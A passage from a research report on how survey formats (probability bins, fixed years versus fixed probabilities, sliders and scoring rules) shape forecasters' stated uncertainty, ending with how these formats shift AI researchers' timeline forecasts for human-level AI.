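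Haran's explanation is that people begin to doubt themselves when the form shows a much wider span of values than the narrow cluster they remember. He did not measure doubt directly, and he notes that simpler ways of creating doubt might work as well.

### Wider ranges without more doubt

A computed range may also widen because people shown a row of empty bins feel they ought to put a little probability in each, even those they consider impossible. Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, point out that earlier experiments could not rule this out because they measured confidence with different instruments in the SPIES and comparison groups.

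The researchers measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants made a best guess, such as how many points a football team would score in an upcoming game. Some also filled in bins for that quantity, either before or after the guess depending on the study, while others gave a 90% range or did neither. Everyone then rated their confidence in the guess on a nine-point scale and stated the chance that it was right, which usually meant within five points of the outcome. In one study they could also bet a 20-cent bonus on being right. Across ten preregistered studies with about 11,000 people, filling in bins never reliably lowered confidence and usually raised it a little.

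In the *Supplementary Materials* to that paper, Hu and Simmons also compare people's stated chances of being right with how often they were right. The table shows five of those comparisons.

| What people guessed | Stated chance of being right, no bins | Stated chance, after or before filling bins | How often they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in American football games | 59% | 63% | 36–39% |
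| Other people's preferences | 47% | 51–52% | 23% |
| Other people's preferences, new questions | 51% | 51% | 17% |
| Points in basketball games | 57% | 62% | 33–35% |
| Points in basketball games, a week later | 56% | 61% | 42% |

An increase of four or five percentage points is small compared with the existing overconfidence. The effect also tended to fade over successive questions. In the larger study of preferences, filling in bins raised confidence ratings by 0.32 standard deviations on the first question but only 0.09 on the fourth. An expert who fills in bins for dozens of events may hardly be affected. The bets moved in the same direction as the ratings, but not reliably.

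The ranges computed from bins were mostly wider than the ranges people stated, as Haran and colleagues had found. When people predicted the winning margin of a football game, the computed ranges were about 39 points wide and the stated ranges about 19. Yet the two groups were almost equally confident that their chosen team would win, at 68% and 69%. In the larger study of preferences, people who filled in bins produced ranges nearly five percentage points wider than those of people who stated a range. The wider ranges alone would suggest that they were less sure, but they were more confident in their best guess.

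SPIES ranges were not always wider than stated ranges. In one football study, they averaged about 19 points, compared with nearly 23 for stated ranges. Hu and Simmons again suspect the end bins, because the calculation cut off every SPIES range at fixed limits and the form's bins may have discouraged extreme answers. In another football study, both formats gave ranges about 22 points wide, but a realistic 90% range would have been well over 30 points wide, since guesses came within five points of the score only 38% of the time.

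### Why would filling in bins make people surer?

Hu and Simmons expected the opposite result and spent several studies looking for the cause. Asking people for their three best guesses raised confidence too. Asking them only to tick the possible outcomes did not, and in one study it lowered confidence ratings slightly. But when people ticked the possible outcomes and then gave probabilities, their confidence rose about as much as when they only gave probabilities. Dividing up the probability therefore seems to matter more than seeing all the outcomes.

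People generally put most of their probability close to their best guess. In one of the basketball studies, 83% of it went into three of the nine bins, the one containing the guess and those on either side. People who have just put that much probability around their own guess may take it as a sign that the guess is good. Hu and Simmons also mention the "dud-alternative" effect, in which weak alternatives make a favourite look stronger, and a row of bins includes many weak alternatives.

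They also found some support for their suspicion about unwanted probabilities. Among the people who ticked the possible outcomes before filling in the bins, 62% in one study and 65% in another gave some probability to an outcome they had not ticked. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an outcome with a 1% chance may well not count as "possible" in everyday speech. A person could leave it unticked and then sincerely give it 1%.

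The evidence is also limited because the confidence questions were about the middle of the distribution, while a 90% range depends on its tails. Someone could start with a 60% chance that their best guess is within five points and a 90% range of ten points either way, then fill in the bins and end with a 65% chance and a range of twelve points either way. They would be surer of their best guess but also allow for larger errors. Both changes can be sincere, so higher confidence in the best guess doesn't prove that the wider range misrepresents what they believe.

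The follow-up on carryover is more direct evidence about the range. Hu and Simmons asked 1,915 people for a best guess, had half of them fill in bins, and then asked everyone for a 90% range for the same quantity. Those who had filled in bins gave ranges no wider than the others did. If filling in the bins had made distant outcomes seem likelier to them, their ranges should have been wider. The study differs from the presidents experiment, where the wider ranges came on later questions and nobody had first given a best guess. But it is a cleaner test of whether people would endorse the width computed from their bins.

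### Too flat and still overconfident

Moore, Carter and Yang (2015), in *Wide of the mark*, asked people about random outcomes whose true probabilities the researchers knew. One of their devices was a Galton board, in which a ball bounces down through rows of pegs and lands in one of several bins. People's distributions were too flat, with too little probability in the middle bins and too much at the edges. This result seemed at first to conflict with the idea that overprecision comes from distributions that are too narrow.

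Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, explain how both findings can be true. People in the Galton board study gave distributions wider than the real one, but their ranges still missed too often. A forecaster has to allow for variation in the outcomes and also for being wrong about their centre or spread. Suppose the outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the forecaster's estimate of the centre is also typically off by 10. The forecaster then needs a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 10² + 10²). If the forecaster reports 12, the curve is wider than the real one, but its 90% ranges will catch only about 84% of outcomes.

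Soll and colleagues then used a form much like SPIES to ask 594 people about everyday quantities in randomly chosen American cities, such as a worker's commute time, a household's income and a home's value. Participants set a slider for each bin, and the researchers scaled the settings to add up to 100%. People were not well calibrated even after filling in the whole distribution, and on average gave their favoured bins a probability about 10 percentage points higher than the true one.

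To find the cause, the researchers scored how concentrated each distribution was, from 0 for equal probability in every bin to 1 for everything in one bin. People's distributions scored 0.44 on average and the real ones 0.40, so people had a fair idea of how much commutes and incomes vary. But given how often they favoured the wrong bins, well-calibrated distributions would have scored only 0.24. People had added almost no extra spread to allow for their own ignorance.

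A second result from the same experiment supports this reading. Some participants learned the median for each city, which made them more accurate. They should have given tighter distributions than the participants who had to guess the median, but the two groups' distributions were equally concentrated. An AI researcher could make the same mistake by giving a spread of dates that reflects how uneven technical progress usually is, without widening it to allow for the chance that the date they started from is wrong.

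*Lay understanding of probability distributions* (Goldstein and Rothschild, 2014) also provides evidence in favour of asking for the whole distribution. Goldstein and Rothschild controlled the information each participant saw, so every question had a known right answer. Ranges computed from a whole distribution were more accurate than the ranges people gave directly. People apparently knew more about the spread than they could express as two numbers. This fits the earlier finding that people judge ranges better than they produce them, and means at least some of the extra width in a SPIES range reflects what people know.

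SPIES therefore changes the ranges people report more reliably than it changes what they believe. It usually produces a wider range, and in the experiments by Haran and colleagues that range contained the truth more often. There is little sign that it makes people less sure of their best guess, and it may make them slightly surer. It is still unclear whether people come to see extreme outcomes as more likely. The wider range is probably the better one for planning around a forecast, but it is a poor guide to how unsure the experts feel. A survey that switched from asking for ranges to asking for probabilities in bins could show a jump in "uncertainty" even if no expert had changed their mind. Hu and Simmons used no expert samples, so the size of any such jump among AI researchers is unknown.

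### The bins are part of the question

Whoever designs the form also has to choose where to divide the bins. People tend to lean towards giving every listed possibility the same probability, so their answers depend on how the form divides up the outcomes. Psychologists call this partition dependence. In the best-known demonstration, from 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week. They asked others for the chance that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. These are the same event, but the first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is the hottest day or it isn't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day. Answers leaned towards one in two with the first wording and one in seven with the second.

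The four layouts in the Washington temperature experiment show something similar for ranges. Haran's dissertation gives the results for each layout, not counting the two open-ended bins.

| Bin size | Number of bins | Average width of 90% range | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°F | 20 | 25.5°F | 62% |
| 10°F | 10 | 33.4°F | 81% |
| 10°F | 20 | 33.5°F | 69% |
| 20°F | 10 | 45.0°F | 83% |

Doubling the span of the whole scale made no difference as long as the bins stayed 10°F wide, but people with 20°F bins gave ranges almost 1.8 times as wide as people with 5°F bins. People used more bins when they had more available, averaging 6.4 out of twenty and 4.2 out of ten, but not enough to cancel the effect of bin size. Each group had only 21 to 26 people, so the hit rates are too noisy to rank the layouts. The difference in range widths is clearer, and it means that a surveyor can make the same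 respondents look more or less certain by changing the size of the bins.

A simple formula gives a feel for what this could do to AI dates. Suppose people report a mixture of their real belief and an equal share for each of *N* bins:

reported probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* / *N*,

where *w* is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. Take the expert from the start of the section, whose real belief puts 8% after 2064, and set *w* at 0.25 purely for illustration. On the five-bin form, the expert reports 11% for "later". Now split "later" into "2065–2100", "after 2100" and "never". The three late bins together receive about 17%, although the expert's belief is the same. The median barely moves, from mid-2042 to early 2043, so nearly all of the change is in the late tail.

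Splitting the early years has a larger effect on the median. If the form lists each year from 2025 to 2034 separately and keeps the other four bins, the expert's reported chance of arrival by the end of 2034 rises from 24% to 37%, and the median falls to early 2039. A surveyor might well choose a form with many near-term bins because readers care most about the next few years, but that form could make AI look closer than the experts believe it is.

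The pull towards equal shares would also tend to bring experts' medians closer together, because it draws everyone towards the same flat distribution. Each person's distribution would usually grow wider. A reader might therefore think the experts are unsure and broadly agree, when they hold firmer and more varied views.

### Where to put "never"

A form that asks for AI dates needs a "never" option. Without one, experts who doubt that the event will happen must put that doubt in the last dated bin, where it looks like a late forecast. But "never" has no width in years. An expert who gives it 15% has only 85% left for dates, so they have no 90% range of dates. The analyst can report a range that assumes the event happens and separately state the chance that it doesn't. Haran and colleagues treated extreme temperatures as bins of ordinary width, but doing the same with "never" would produce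 a range with a meaningless end date.

The surveyor can instead ask first whether the event will ever happen and then for dates assuming that it does, much as LEAP did for AGI before 2100. This keeps "never" out of the bins, but a yes-or-no question pulls answers towards 50%. With *w* at 0.25 again, an expert who sees a 10% chance of "never" would report 20% on the yes-or-no question, but 10% if "never" were one of ten bins. Real experts may feel a weaker pull, especially on a question they have thought about for years, but both layouts influence the answers.

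The on-screen controls also affect the distributions people give. Hu and Simmons (2024), in *Different methods elicit different belief distributions*, compared sliders with Distribution Builder, a tool in which people stack markers in bins, much like the chips in the roulette method. In ten studies with 14,553 people, slider users were more likely to start with the lowest bins and put too much probability there. On a form about AI timelines, the lowest bins are usually the earliest dates. Distribution Builder was generally more accurate, though results were mixed when the true distribution had a long tail towards high values, as forecasts of distant dates often do.

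In the *Supplementary Materials* to the 2024 paper, Hu and Simmons report a study in which they reversed the order of the sliders. The usual sliders had done worse than Distribution Builder when the long tail was at the low end, and the reversed sliders did worse when it was at the high end. In another study, they made the bins unequal, so that a symmetrical distribution looked lopsided on the screen and a lopsided one looked symmetrical. The relative accuracy of the two tools tended to depend on the shape on the screen, and unequal bins made people somewhat less accurate overall. Forms for forecasting AI dates often have unequal bins, such as one that covers five years and another that covers thirty.

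A surveyor can measure *w*, the weight that answers give to an equal split across the bins, by randomly assigning each half of a panel a different layout. If the period after 2064 is one bin out of five for one half and three out of seven for the other, the share reported for that period would differ by *w* × (3/7 − 1/5), or about 0.23*w*. A gap of 5.7 percentage points would mean *w* is about 0.25, and the analyst could then remove the equal split's contribution to estimate what the experts believed.

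## Is it better to fix the values or to fix the probabilities?

A surveyor who uses bins fixes the values in advance and asks for the probabilities. As with dates in the fixed-year format, the surveyor can also ask about one value at a time, such as how likely it is that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. In the fixed-probability format, the surveyor would instead ask for the number that Canada's population had a 75% chance of being below. Researchers have compared the two approaches since the 1970s, and which one performs better depends largely on what they measure.

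### Surprises in the tails

The question about Canada comes from an experiment that Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards first reported in 1975 and published in 1978. Students gave probability distributions for 20 quantities. Two groups saw five fixed probabilities, which were written as odds for one of the groups, and gave a value to match each. Three groups saw five fixed values and gave the chance that the true figure was higher than each. One of these groups answered in probabilities, one in odds and one in odds on a logarithmic scale.

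| What people gave | Truth outside the 98% range | Truth between the quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| Values at set probabilities | 34% | 42% |
| Values at set odds | 24% | 53% |
| Probabilities at set values | 5% | 57% |
| Odds at set values | 5% | 47% |
| Odds at set values, logarithmic scale | 20% | 31% |
| Perfect calibration | 2% | 50% |

Fixing the values seems to have nearly solved the problem of true answers falling too often in the tails of people's distributions, except in the group with the logarithmic scale. But each group had only seven to nine people.

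A larger follow-up casts doubt on fixing the values as a remedy. Fujii, Seaver and Edwards (1977), in *New and Old Biases in Subjective Probability Distributions*, asked 66 students about 18 percentages, such as the share of Californians living in Los Angeles County. Some students wrote a percentage for each of five set odds. The others saw five percentages, one of which was the true one, and gave odds that the truth was higher or lower. The truth fell outside the 98% range about 33% of the time when students supplied the percentages, but only 4% to 6% of the time when they supplied the odds. Supplying the odds was, if anything, worse in the middle of the distribution. The range between the quartiles, which should contain the truth half the time, contained it 35% of the time when students supplied the percentages and 26% to 32% of the time when they supplied the odds.

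Fujii and colleagues suggest that people avoid extreme answers in both formats, with opposite results. Students who don't like writing 2% or 98% will give 1st and 99th percentiles that are too close together, and some true values will fall outside. When students give odds instead, the truth counts as outside the range only if they gave odds of at least 99:1 against it, so those who don't like writing such odds will almost never be surprised. Someone who answered 20:1 to every question would have no surprises, however little they knew. The low figure for the quartiles may have a similar cause, since the truth counts as inside them only at odds of 3:1 or less, and students tended to avoid odds between 1:1 and 2:1.

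The logarithmic scale in the earlier experiment fits this account. On such a scale, 100:1 is only twice as far from even odds as 10:1, so people may have been more willing to give such extreme odds.

Reluctance to write extreme percentages can't be the only explanation, though. When the truth lay between 40% and 60%, students who supplied percentages still had surprises about 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 7% for those who supplied odds. On the same questions, the truth fell between the quartiles 52% of the time for students who supplied percentages, close to the ideal 50%, and about a third of the time for those who supplied odds.

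Other early comparisons also disagree. Pitz had 44 students use both formats in 1974 and found that they were worse calibrated when they supplied the values. Murphy and Winkler found the reverse among their weather forecasters. The five who gave percentiles were better calibrated than the four who named a median and then gave the probability that the temperature would fall within fixed ranges of 5°F and 9°F around it. Those four consistently gave probabilities that were too high. Nine people are too few to settle the question, but they were professionals doing something close to their daily work. Forecasts can still be too narrow when the values are fixed. In a 1971 study by Staël von Holstein, 28 people divided their probability among four or eight weather bins, and about 30% of the outcomes fell outside the 98% ranges that their answers implied.

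Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) compared the two methods in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* and found a slight but consistent advantage for fixing the values. They used a probability wheel, a disc with one part coloured. Participants chose between a bet that paid if the wheel stopped on the coloured part and one that paid if, for example, the quantity being estimated was below some value. To fix the probability, the researchers kept the coloured part the same size and changed the value until the participant found the bets equally attractive. To fix the value, they changed the size of the coloured part instead. Fixing the values gave more accurate and more precise percentiles, and participants' answers were more often in a logically possible order. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

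### Scoring bins and percentiles

Scoring rules, which avoid the weaknesses of hit rates, work differently for bins and for percentiles, as one forecast shows. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, asked people how many Russian roubles a US dollar would buy on 31 May 2024. Suppose a forecaster's 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles are 80, 86, 90, 94 and 100 roubles. On the form with bins, a forecaster with the same belief would give roughly the following probabilities.

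| Under 80 | 80–85 | 85–90 | 90–95 | 95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 28% | 28% | 22% |

Suppose also that the rate turns out to be 92. The Brier score compares each bin's probability *p* with its outcome *o*, which is 1 for the bin that contains the truth and 0 for the others:

Brier score = Σ (*p* − *o*)².

The Brier score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Here it is 0.05² + 0.17² + 0.28² + 0.72² + 0.22², or about 0.68.

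The Brier score ignores the order of the bins. If the forecaster swapped the 28% in the 85–90 bin with the 5% in the lowest bin, the score would still be 0.68, though the forecast would clearly be worse. The ordered version avoids this by scoring the cumulative curve at each boundary between bins. With *N* bins, it is

ordered Brier score = 2/(*N* − 1) × Σ (*C* − *D*)²,

where *C* is the probability the forecaster puts below a boundary, and *D* is 1 if the truth is below it and 0 if not. The four values of *C* are 0.05, 0.22, 0.50 and 0.78, and only the last boundary, 95, is above the truth. The score is therefore ½ × (0.05² + 0.22² + 0.50² + 0.22²), or about 0.17. After the swap it rises to 0.29.

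For percentiles, the usual choice is the quantile score, also called the pinball loss. If the forecaster gives the value *q* for the probability *τ*, and the truth is *x*, the loss is

The loss is *τ* × (*x* − *q*) if the true value *x* is at or above *q*, and (1 − *τ*) × (*q* − *x*) if it is below.

For a 95th percentile, each rouble the forecast is too low adds 19 times as much to the loss as each rouble it is too high. Forecasters therefore minimise their average loss by giving a value they think has a 95% chance of being at or above the truth. The five losses in the example are 0.6, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4 roubles, an average of 0.8.

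Adding the losses for the two ends of a range gives a score for the whole range. Han and Budescu (2019), in *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators*, use this sum as the Q score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. A 90% range loses 5% of its width, plus the distance from its nearer end to the true value if it misses. The range of 80 to 100 roubles contains the true value, 92, so it scores −1.0.

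### Can the scores be put on one scale?

The forecaster in the example scored 0.17 on the bins and 0.8 on the percentiles. The belief and the outcome were the same, so the gap comes only from the scoring. If the question had asked for kopecks instead of roubles, the percentile score would have been 80 and the bin score would still have been 0.17.

Dividing by some standard amount would deal with the units but not with surprising outcomes. If the rouble had fallen sharply and the rate had reached 100, the percentile score would have been 2.8 and the ordered Brier score 0.45. At a rate of 192, the percentile score would have been 48.8, but the ordered Brier score would still have been 0.45, because both outcomes are in the top bin. A single very bad score can therefore dominate a forecaster's average in the percentile format, while the top bin limits how much an extreme outcome can worsen the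 score in the binned format.

Raw scores can mislead even within one format. Han and Budescu consider a perfectly calibrated person forecasting a quantity that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty for width is about 0.34 for this person's 50% ranges and 0.16 for their 90% ranges, though both are the correct width.

Their solution, which they call the quantile metric, replaces a raw score with a rank. They designed it for combined forecasts, such as the median of a group's answers. If a combined forecast has a better Brier score than 80% of the individual forecasters, it gets 80%. For a combined range, the rank is based on Q scores instead, so both results are on a scale from 0 to 100%. "Quantile" here refers to the combined forecast's rank among individual forecasters, not to the percentiles in anyone's forecast.

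Han and Budescu compared the two methods using forecasts that 60 accounting students had made for 40 share prices. The students gave 50%, 70% and 90% ranges for each price, as well as the probability that it would be above $20. When the researchers combined all 60 students' forecasts by taking medians, the combined probabilities did at least as well as 90% of the individuals. The combined ranges did at least as well as 83% of the individuals for the 50% range, 85% for the 70% range and 93% for the 90% range.

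These results show how much each format gains from combining people's answers, but not which format produces better forecasts. If one format made every student and the combined forecast twice as inaccurate, the ranks would be the same. The ranks also depend on which score is used. When the researchers averaged the 50% ranges instead of taking medians, the result reached the 68th percentile by Q score but only the 53rd by hit rate.

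For comparing two formats, it makes more sense to turn each person's answers into a complete curve and then score all the curves in the same way. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, were already working on scoring rules for whole distributions. The best-known rule today, the continuous ranked probability score, is

∫ (*F*(*x*) − *H*(*x*))² d*x*,

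where *F* is the forecaster's cumulative curve and *H* jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value.

The ordered Brier score and the quantile score both roughly approximate the continuous ranked probability score. The sum of squared gaps multiplied by the bin width approaches it as the bins narrow, and twice the average quantile loss approaches it as evenly spaced percentiles get closer together. In the rouble example, the first calculation gives 0.35 × 5, or about 1.7 roubles, and the second gives 1.6. A bell curve with a median of 90 and a standard deviation of 6, which fits the forecaster's answers well, scores about 1.7. The original scores of 0.17 and 0.8 therefore nearly agree once they are on the same scale. The analyst still has to guess the shape of the curve between and beyond the answers, and a bad guess about the tails could favour one format.

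### Which format finds the good forecasters?

Zhu and colleagues wanted to know which format better identifies skilled forecasters. They recruited 1,147 people online for a series of surveys, five of which contained forecasting questions. The questions were divided into five forms of six, and people answered with either five percentiles or probabilities for five bins. Everyone answered the same two forms in the first and last forecasting surveys, switching each form from bins to percentiles or the reverse. They answered the other three forms in between.

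If a format measures skill well, people who do well in one survey should do well in another. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 with percentiles and 0.26 with bins. Because of the swap, each correlation compares accuracy on different questions, which is a stricter test than repeating the same ones. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in people's accuracy in the first and last surveys with percentiles, but only 17% with bins.

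A standard formula from psychological testing gives a sense of the difference. If a test has a reliability of *r*, a test of the same kind that is *k* times as long should have a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

A test with a reliability of 0.26 has to be four times as long to reach 0.58. About 24 questions with bins would therefore rank people as reliably as six questions with percentiles, if the extra questions were similar.

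Simulating forecasters helped explain the result. When the outcome was close to what people expected, scores for bins fell within a narrow range, so good and mediocre forecasters got similar scores. When it was far from what they expected, only poor forecasters who had bet heavily on an extreme bin and been lucky could get a perfect score.

This is good evidence for using percentiles to find talented forecasters, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't show that percentiles give ranges of the right width. Suppose everyone in the study had perfectly calibrated 90% ranges and then made them half as wide, without moving their medians. Everyone would now be overprecise, and if errors follow a bell curve, the hit rate would drop from 90% to about 59%. But the people with the best medians would still tend to have the best scores, so the ranking, and therefore the correlation between surveys,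 could stay much the same.

The preprint of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* also reports more errors and signs of misunderstanding with percentiles than with bins. Some people gave five values in descending order, and others gave values that rose and then fell like a bell curve, as though the form had asked how likely each outcome was. The greater confusion agrees with the result Abbas and colleagues got with the wheel. It may account for part of the higher correlation, since people who misread the form in one survey could well misread it in the next and get a bad score both times. A website can refuse answers that are out of order, but someone who has misunderstood the question may then rearrange the numbers until the site accepts them.

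The direct comparisons don't settle which method gives distributions of the right width. In several experiments with students, fewer true answers fell in the tails when the values were fixed, but reluctance to give extreme odds could explain that result by itself. Fixing the probabilities ranked people more reliably, but that doesn't show whether their distributions were the right width.

### Interviews that use both

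Analysts who interview experts in person don't have to choose between fixing the values and fixing the probabilities. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) set out an early procedure for such interviews. The best-known current one is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed. In SHELF, the experts first review the evidence and make their own judgements. They then discuss their differences with a facilitator and try to agree on a distribution that an impartial observer might reasonably hold after hearing them all.

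The facilitator can get each expert's distribution by asking for a median and quartiles, for probabilities at fixed values, or for chips placed in bins. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, describe how SHELF and a similar online tool called MATCH fit a curve to the answers and display it immediately. MATCH also has a hybrid option, in which the expert gives a median and then probabilities for two ranges.

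The curve lets the facilitator check an answer given in one format by asking about it in the other. Suppose an expert on exchange rates gives a median of 90 roubles and quartiles of 86 and 94. A bell curve through these points puts the chance of a rate above 100 at about 5%. The facilitator asks whether that sounds right, and the expert says it should be nearer 10% because they remember past currency crises. The facilitator could then try a curve with heavier tails, such as MATCH's Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which passes through the same three points and gives about 8%. If that still seems too low, the expert may decide that the upper quartile was too low as well. If a survey had collected only the three percentiles, its results would not show whether the expert's probability was 5%, 8% or 10%.

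There is little evidence on how much this helps. Falconer and colleagues cite reviews that found immediate visual feedback beneficial, but feedback can make a process easier to follow and leave experts happier with their curves without making their 90% ranges contain the truth more often. Mikkola and colleagues explain that stronger tests are rare because they would require many high-level experts to spend a long time on unfamiliar software, and because experts differ so much that a small trial would prove little. Checking can also do harm, as it did with Hession and McCarthy's students, who mostly narrowed their quartiles when they adjusted them.

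Showing people how their earlier ranges turned out has better support than showing them a curve. In 1973, Schaefer and Borcherding had 22 students give distributions for 18 proportions in each of four sessions, and told them after each session how well calibrated they had been. Every student both gave percentiles and described an imaginary sample as informative as their own knowledge, such as 12 successes in 20 trials, where a larger sample meant greater certainty. With percentiles, the share of true values outside the 98% range fell from 39% in the first session to 12% in the last. With the imaginary sample, which the students found very difficult, it fell from 50% to 6%. The imaginary sample did worse at first but better after practice, so experiments that test people only once may lead to the wrong choice of format for experts who forecast regularly and find out how they did.

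## What happens when AI researchers are given fixed years instead of fixed probabilities?

In the experiments with students, the choice between fixed values and fixed probabilities mainly changed how often the true value fell in the tails. In surveys of AI researchers, it also shifts the middle of the forecast. In all three rounds of ESPAI, researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years expected AI milestones later than those who gave years for fixed probabilities.

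### Four surveys that used both formats

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013 using only the fixed-probability format. They asked for the years by which human-level AI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Since everyone answered in the same format, the results can't show how much the format affected the dates.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 round of ESPAI, which used both formats. Its 352 respondents had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers saw the format affect answers to all their prediction questions, and they saw the effect in their pilot studies too. According to AI Impacts' short web page *Chance date bias*, workers on Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small paid tasks) also gave later forecasts with fixed years while the survey was being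 prepared. That suggests the effect isn't limited to people who know about AI, but the page gives no figures for the workers and calls the evidence "modest".

In 2022 and 2023, each respondent kept the same randomly chosen format throughout the survey, which Grace and colleagues explain was to minimise confusion. Because nobody answered the same question both ways, ESPAI's results allow a comparison between two groups but don't show how much any one researcher's answer would have changed.

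Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues made the same comparison in 2019 with 289 authors from the same two conferences (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They asked about an easier milestone, "human-level machine intelligence", reached when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

| Survey | How much sooner the 50% date was with fixed probabilities | Basis |
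|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 29% | Regression on individual forecasts |
| 2019 | 43% | Regression on individual forecasts |
| 2023 | 50% | 17 years against 34, from two average curves |

The rising percentages don't show that the effect is growing, because the 2023 figure comes from a different method and the first two are imprecise. (The text of the 2019 paper says 57% sooner. The regression coefficient is −0.57 on the logarithm of the number of years, which makes the fixed-probability dates about 57% *as far away* as the fixed-year dates, or 43% sooner.)

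The appendix to the 2016 survey includes a statistical test of the format effect, in a table about respondents' demographics, although Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who ran their own survey of AI practitioners, objected that the results came without one. The *p*-value is 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the margin of error runs from 1% sooner to 49% sooner. The 2019 result looks stronger on its own, but the format was one of more than a dozen variables in the regression. Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their significant results would remain significant after Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers test many things at once.

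That warning is slightly too strong for this result, because the 2016 survey had already shown which direction to expect. The two surveys also support each other, and an average of their estimates, weighted by precision, puts fixed-probability dates about 35% sooner, more than three standard errors from no effect. The 2023 survey was much larger than either, with 875 people in the fixed-probability group and 837 in the fixed-year group for HLMI. The similar group sizes make it unlikely that one format drove away a large group of researchers with unusual views.

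### What the researchers wrote down

The 17 and 34 years come from curves that AI Impacts fitted and averaged. The raw answers, which Adamczewski lists for HLMI in 2023, show that the fitting didn't create the gap.

| What the form supplied | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | 2 to 20 years |
| 50% chance | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| 90% chance | 50 years | 15 to 100 years |
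| 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |

In the table, the median researcher in the fixed-probability group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. In the fixed-year group, the median probability was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The time to a 50% chance therefore differs by a factor of two in the raw answers, as it does in the fitted curves.

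The last column shows that researchers disagreed greatly in both formats. It doesn't show which format produced more disagreement, because half the table is in years and half is in percentages.

AI Impacts also asked about a nearer event: when machines would be able to do the whole job of a retail salesperson. The median fixed-year answer was a 50% chance within 20 years. In the fixed-probability group, 20 years was the 85th percentile of the answers for a 50% chance, so a typical fixed-year forecast would have been a late one in that group. The median fixed-year answer for 50 years was a 90% chance, but in the fixed-probability group even the 85th-percentile answer for a 90% chance was less than 50 years.

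These figures allow a rough significance test for 2023. At least 85% of the fixed-probability group put the 50% chance within 20 years. In the fixed-year group, a quarter of the researchers gave 30% or less for that date, so at most 75% gave 50% or more. The gap is therefore at least 10 percentage points, and probably much larger. With roughly 390 people in each group, its standard error is about 3 points, so random variation is unlikely to explain even the minimum gap. AI Impacts has published the anonymised data, which would allow a much more precise test.

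### Later, or less certain?

Forecasts with later dates usually span a wider range of years, so the ratio of late to early dates is a better test of whether fixed years also make researchers less certain. The calculation below is a rough check using the HLMI medians in the table. It is new to this report and does not come from Adamczewski's analysis or the survey papers.

It uses the Weibull curve, a common choice for waiting times:

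P(*t*) = 1 − exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*).

*λ* sets how far away the event is, and *k* sets how spread out the dates are relative to that distance. Doubling *λ* doubles every date without changing the ratios between them. Two points determine each group's curve. They are 10% at 5 years and 50% at 20 years for the fixed-probability group, and 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years for the fixed-year group.

| Group | 10% | 50% | 90% | Width in years | Late end ÷ early end |
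|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 5 years | 20 years | 48 years | 43 | 9.7 |
| Fixed years | 10 years | 40 years | 97 years | 87 | 9.7 |

The fixed-year range is twice as wide in years as the fixed-probability range, but the ratio between its ends is the same. The fixed-year curve is the fixed-probability curve stretched by a factor of two, so on this calculation the wider range doesn't reflect any increase in researchers' relative uncertainty.

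The two groups' Weibull curves have the same *k* simply because in both groups the 50% date is four times as far away as the 10% date. The curves add only the 90% dates, and the support for those is uneven. For the fixed-probability group, the curve gives 48 years, close to the median answer of 50. For the fixed-year group, it gives 97 years, but this is extrapolation because AI Impacts didn't ask that group about anything beyond 40 years. That group's curve also gives a 24% chance at 20 years, while the median answer was 30%.

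Six percentage points make a large difference here. If the fixed-year curve instead passes through the medians at 20 and 40 years, the 10% date falls to about 6 years and the 90% date rises to about 140, a ratio of 25. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so a median of 30% could easily reflect a slightly lower estimate. The medians also don't necessarily describe any one person's beliefs, since the median researcher at 10 years may not be the median researcher at 40.

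In four cases, the median fixed-year answer was exactly 10% for one of the dates on the form, so that date can be compared, without using a curve, with the date that the fixed-probability group gave for a 10% chance. Two of these cases come from 49 researchers who answered in 2016 and again, in the same format, for Zhang and colleagues in 2019.

| Event and respondents | 10% date with fixed probabilities | 10% date with fixed years |
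|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023 | 5 years | 10 years |
| FAOL (all occupations), 2023 | 40 years | 50 years |
| HLMI, repeat respondents in 2016 | 17 years | 20 years |
| HLMI, repeat respondents in 2019 | 20 years | 40 years |

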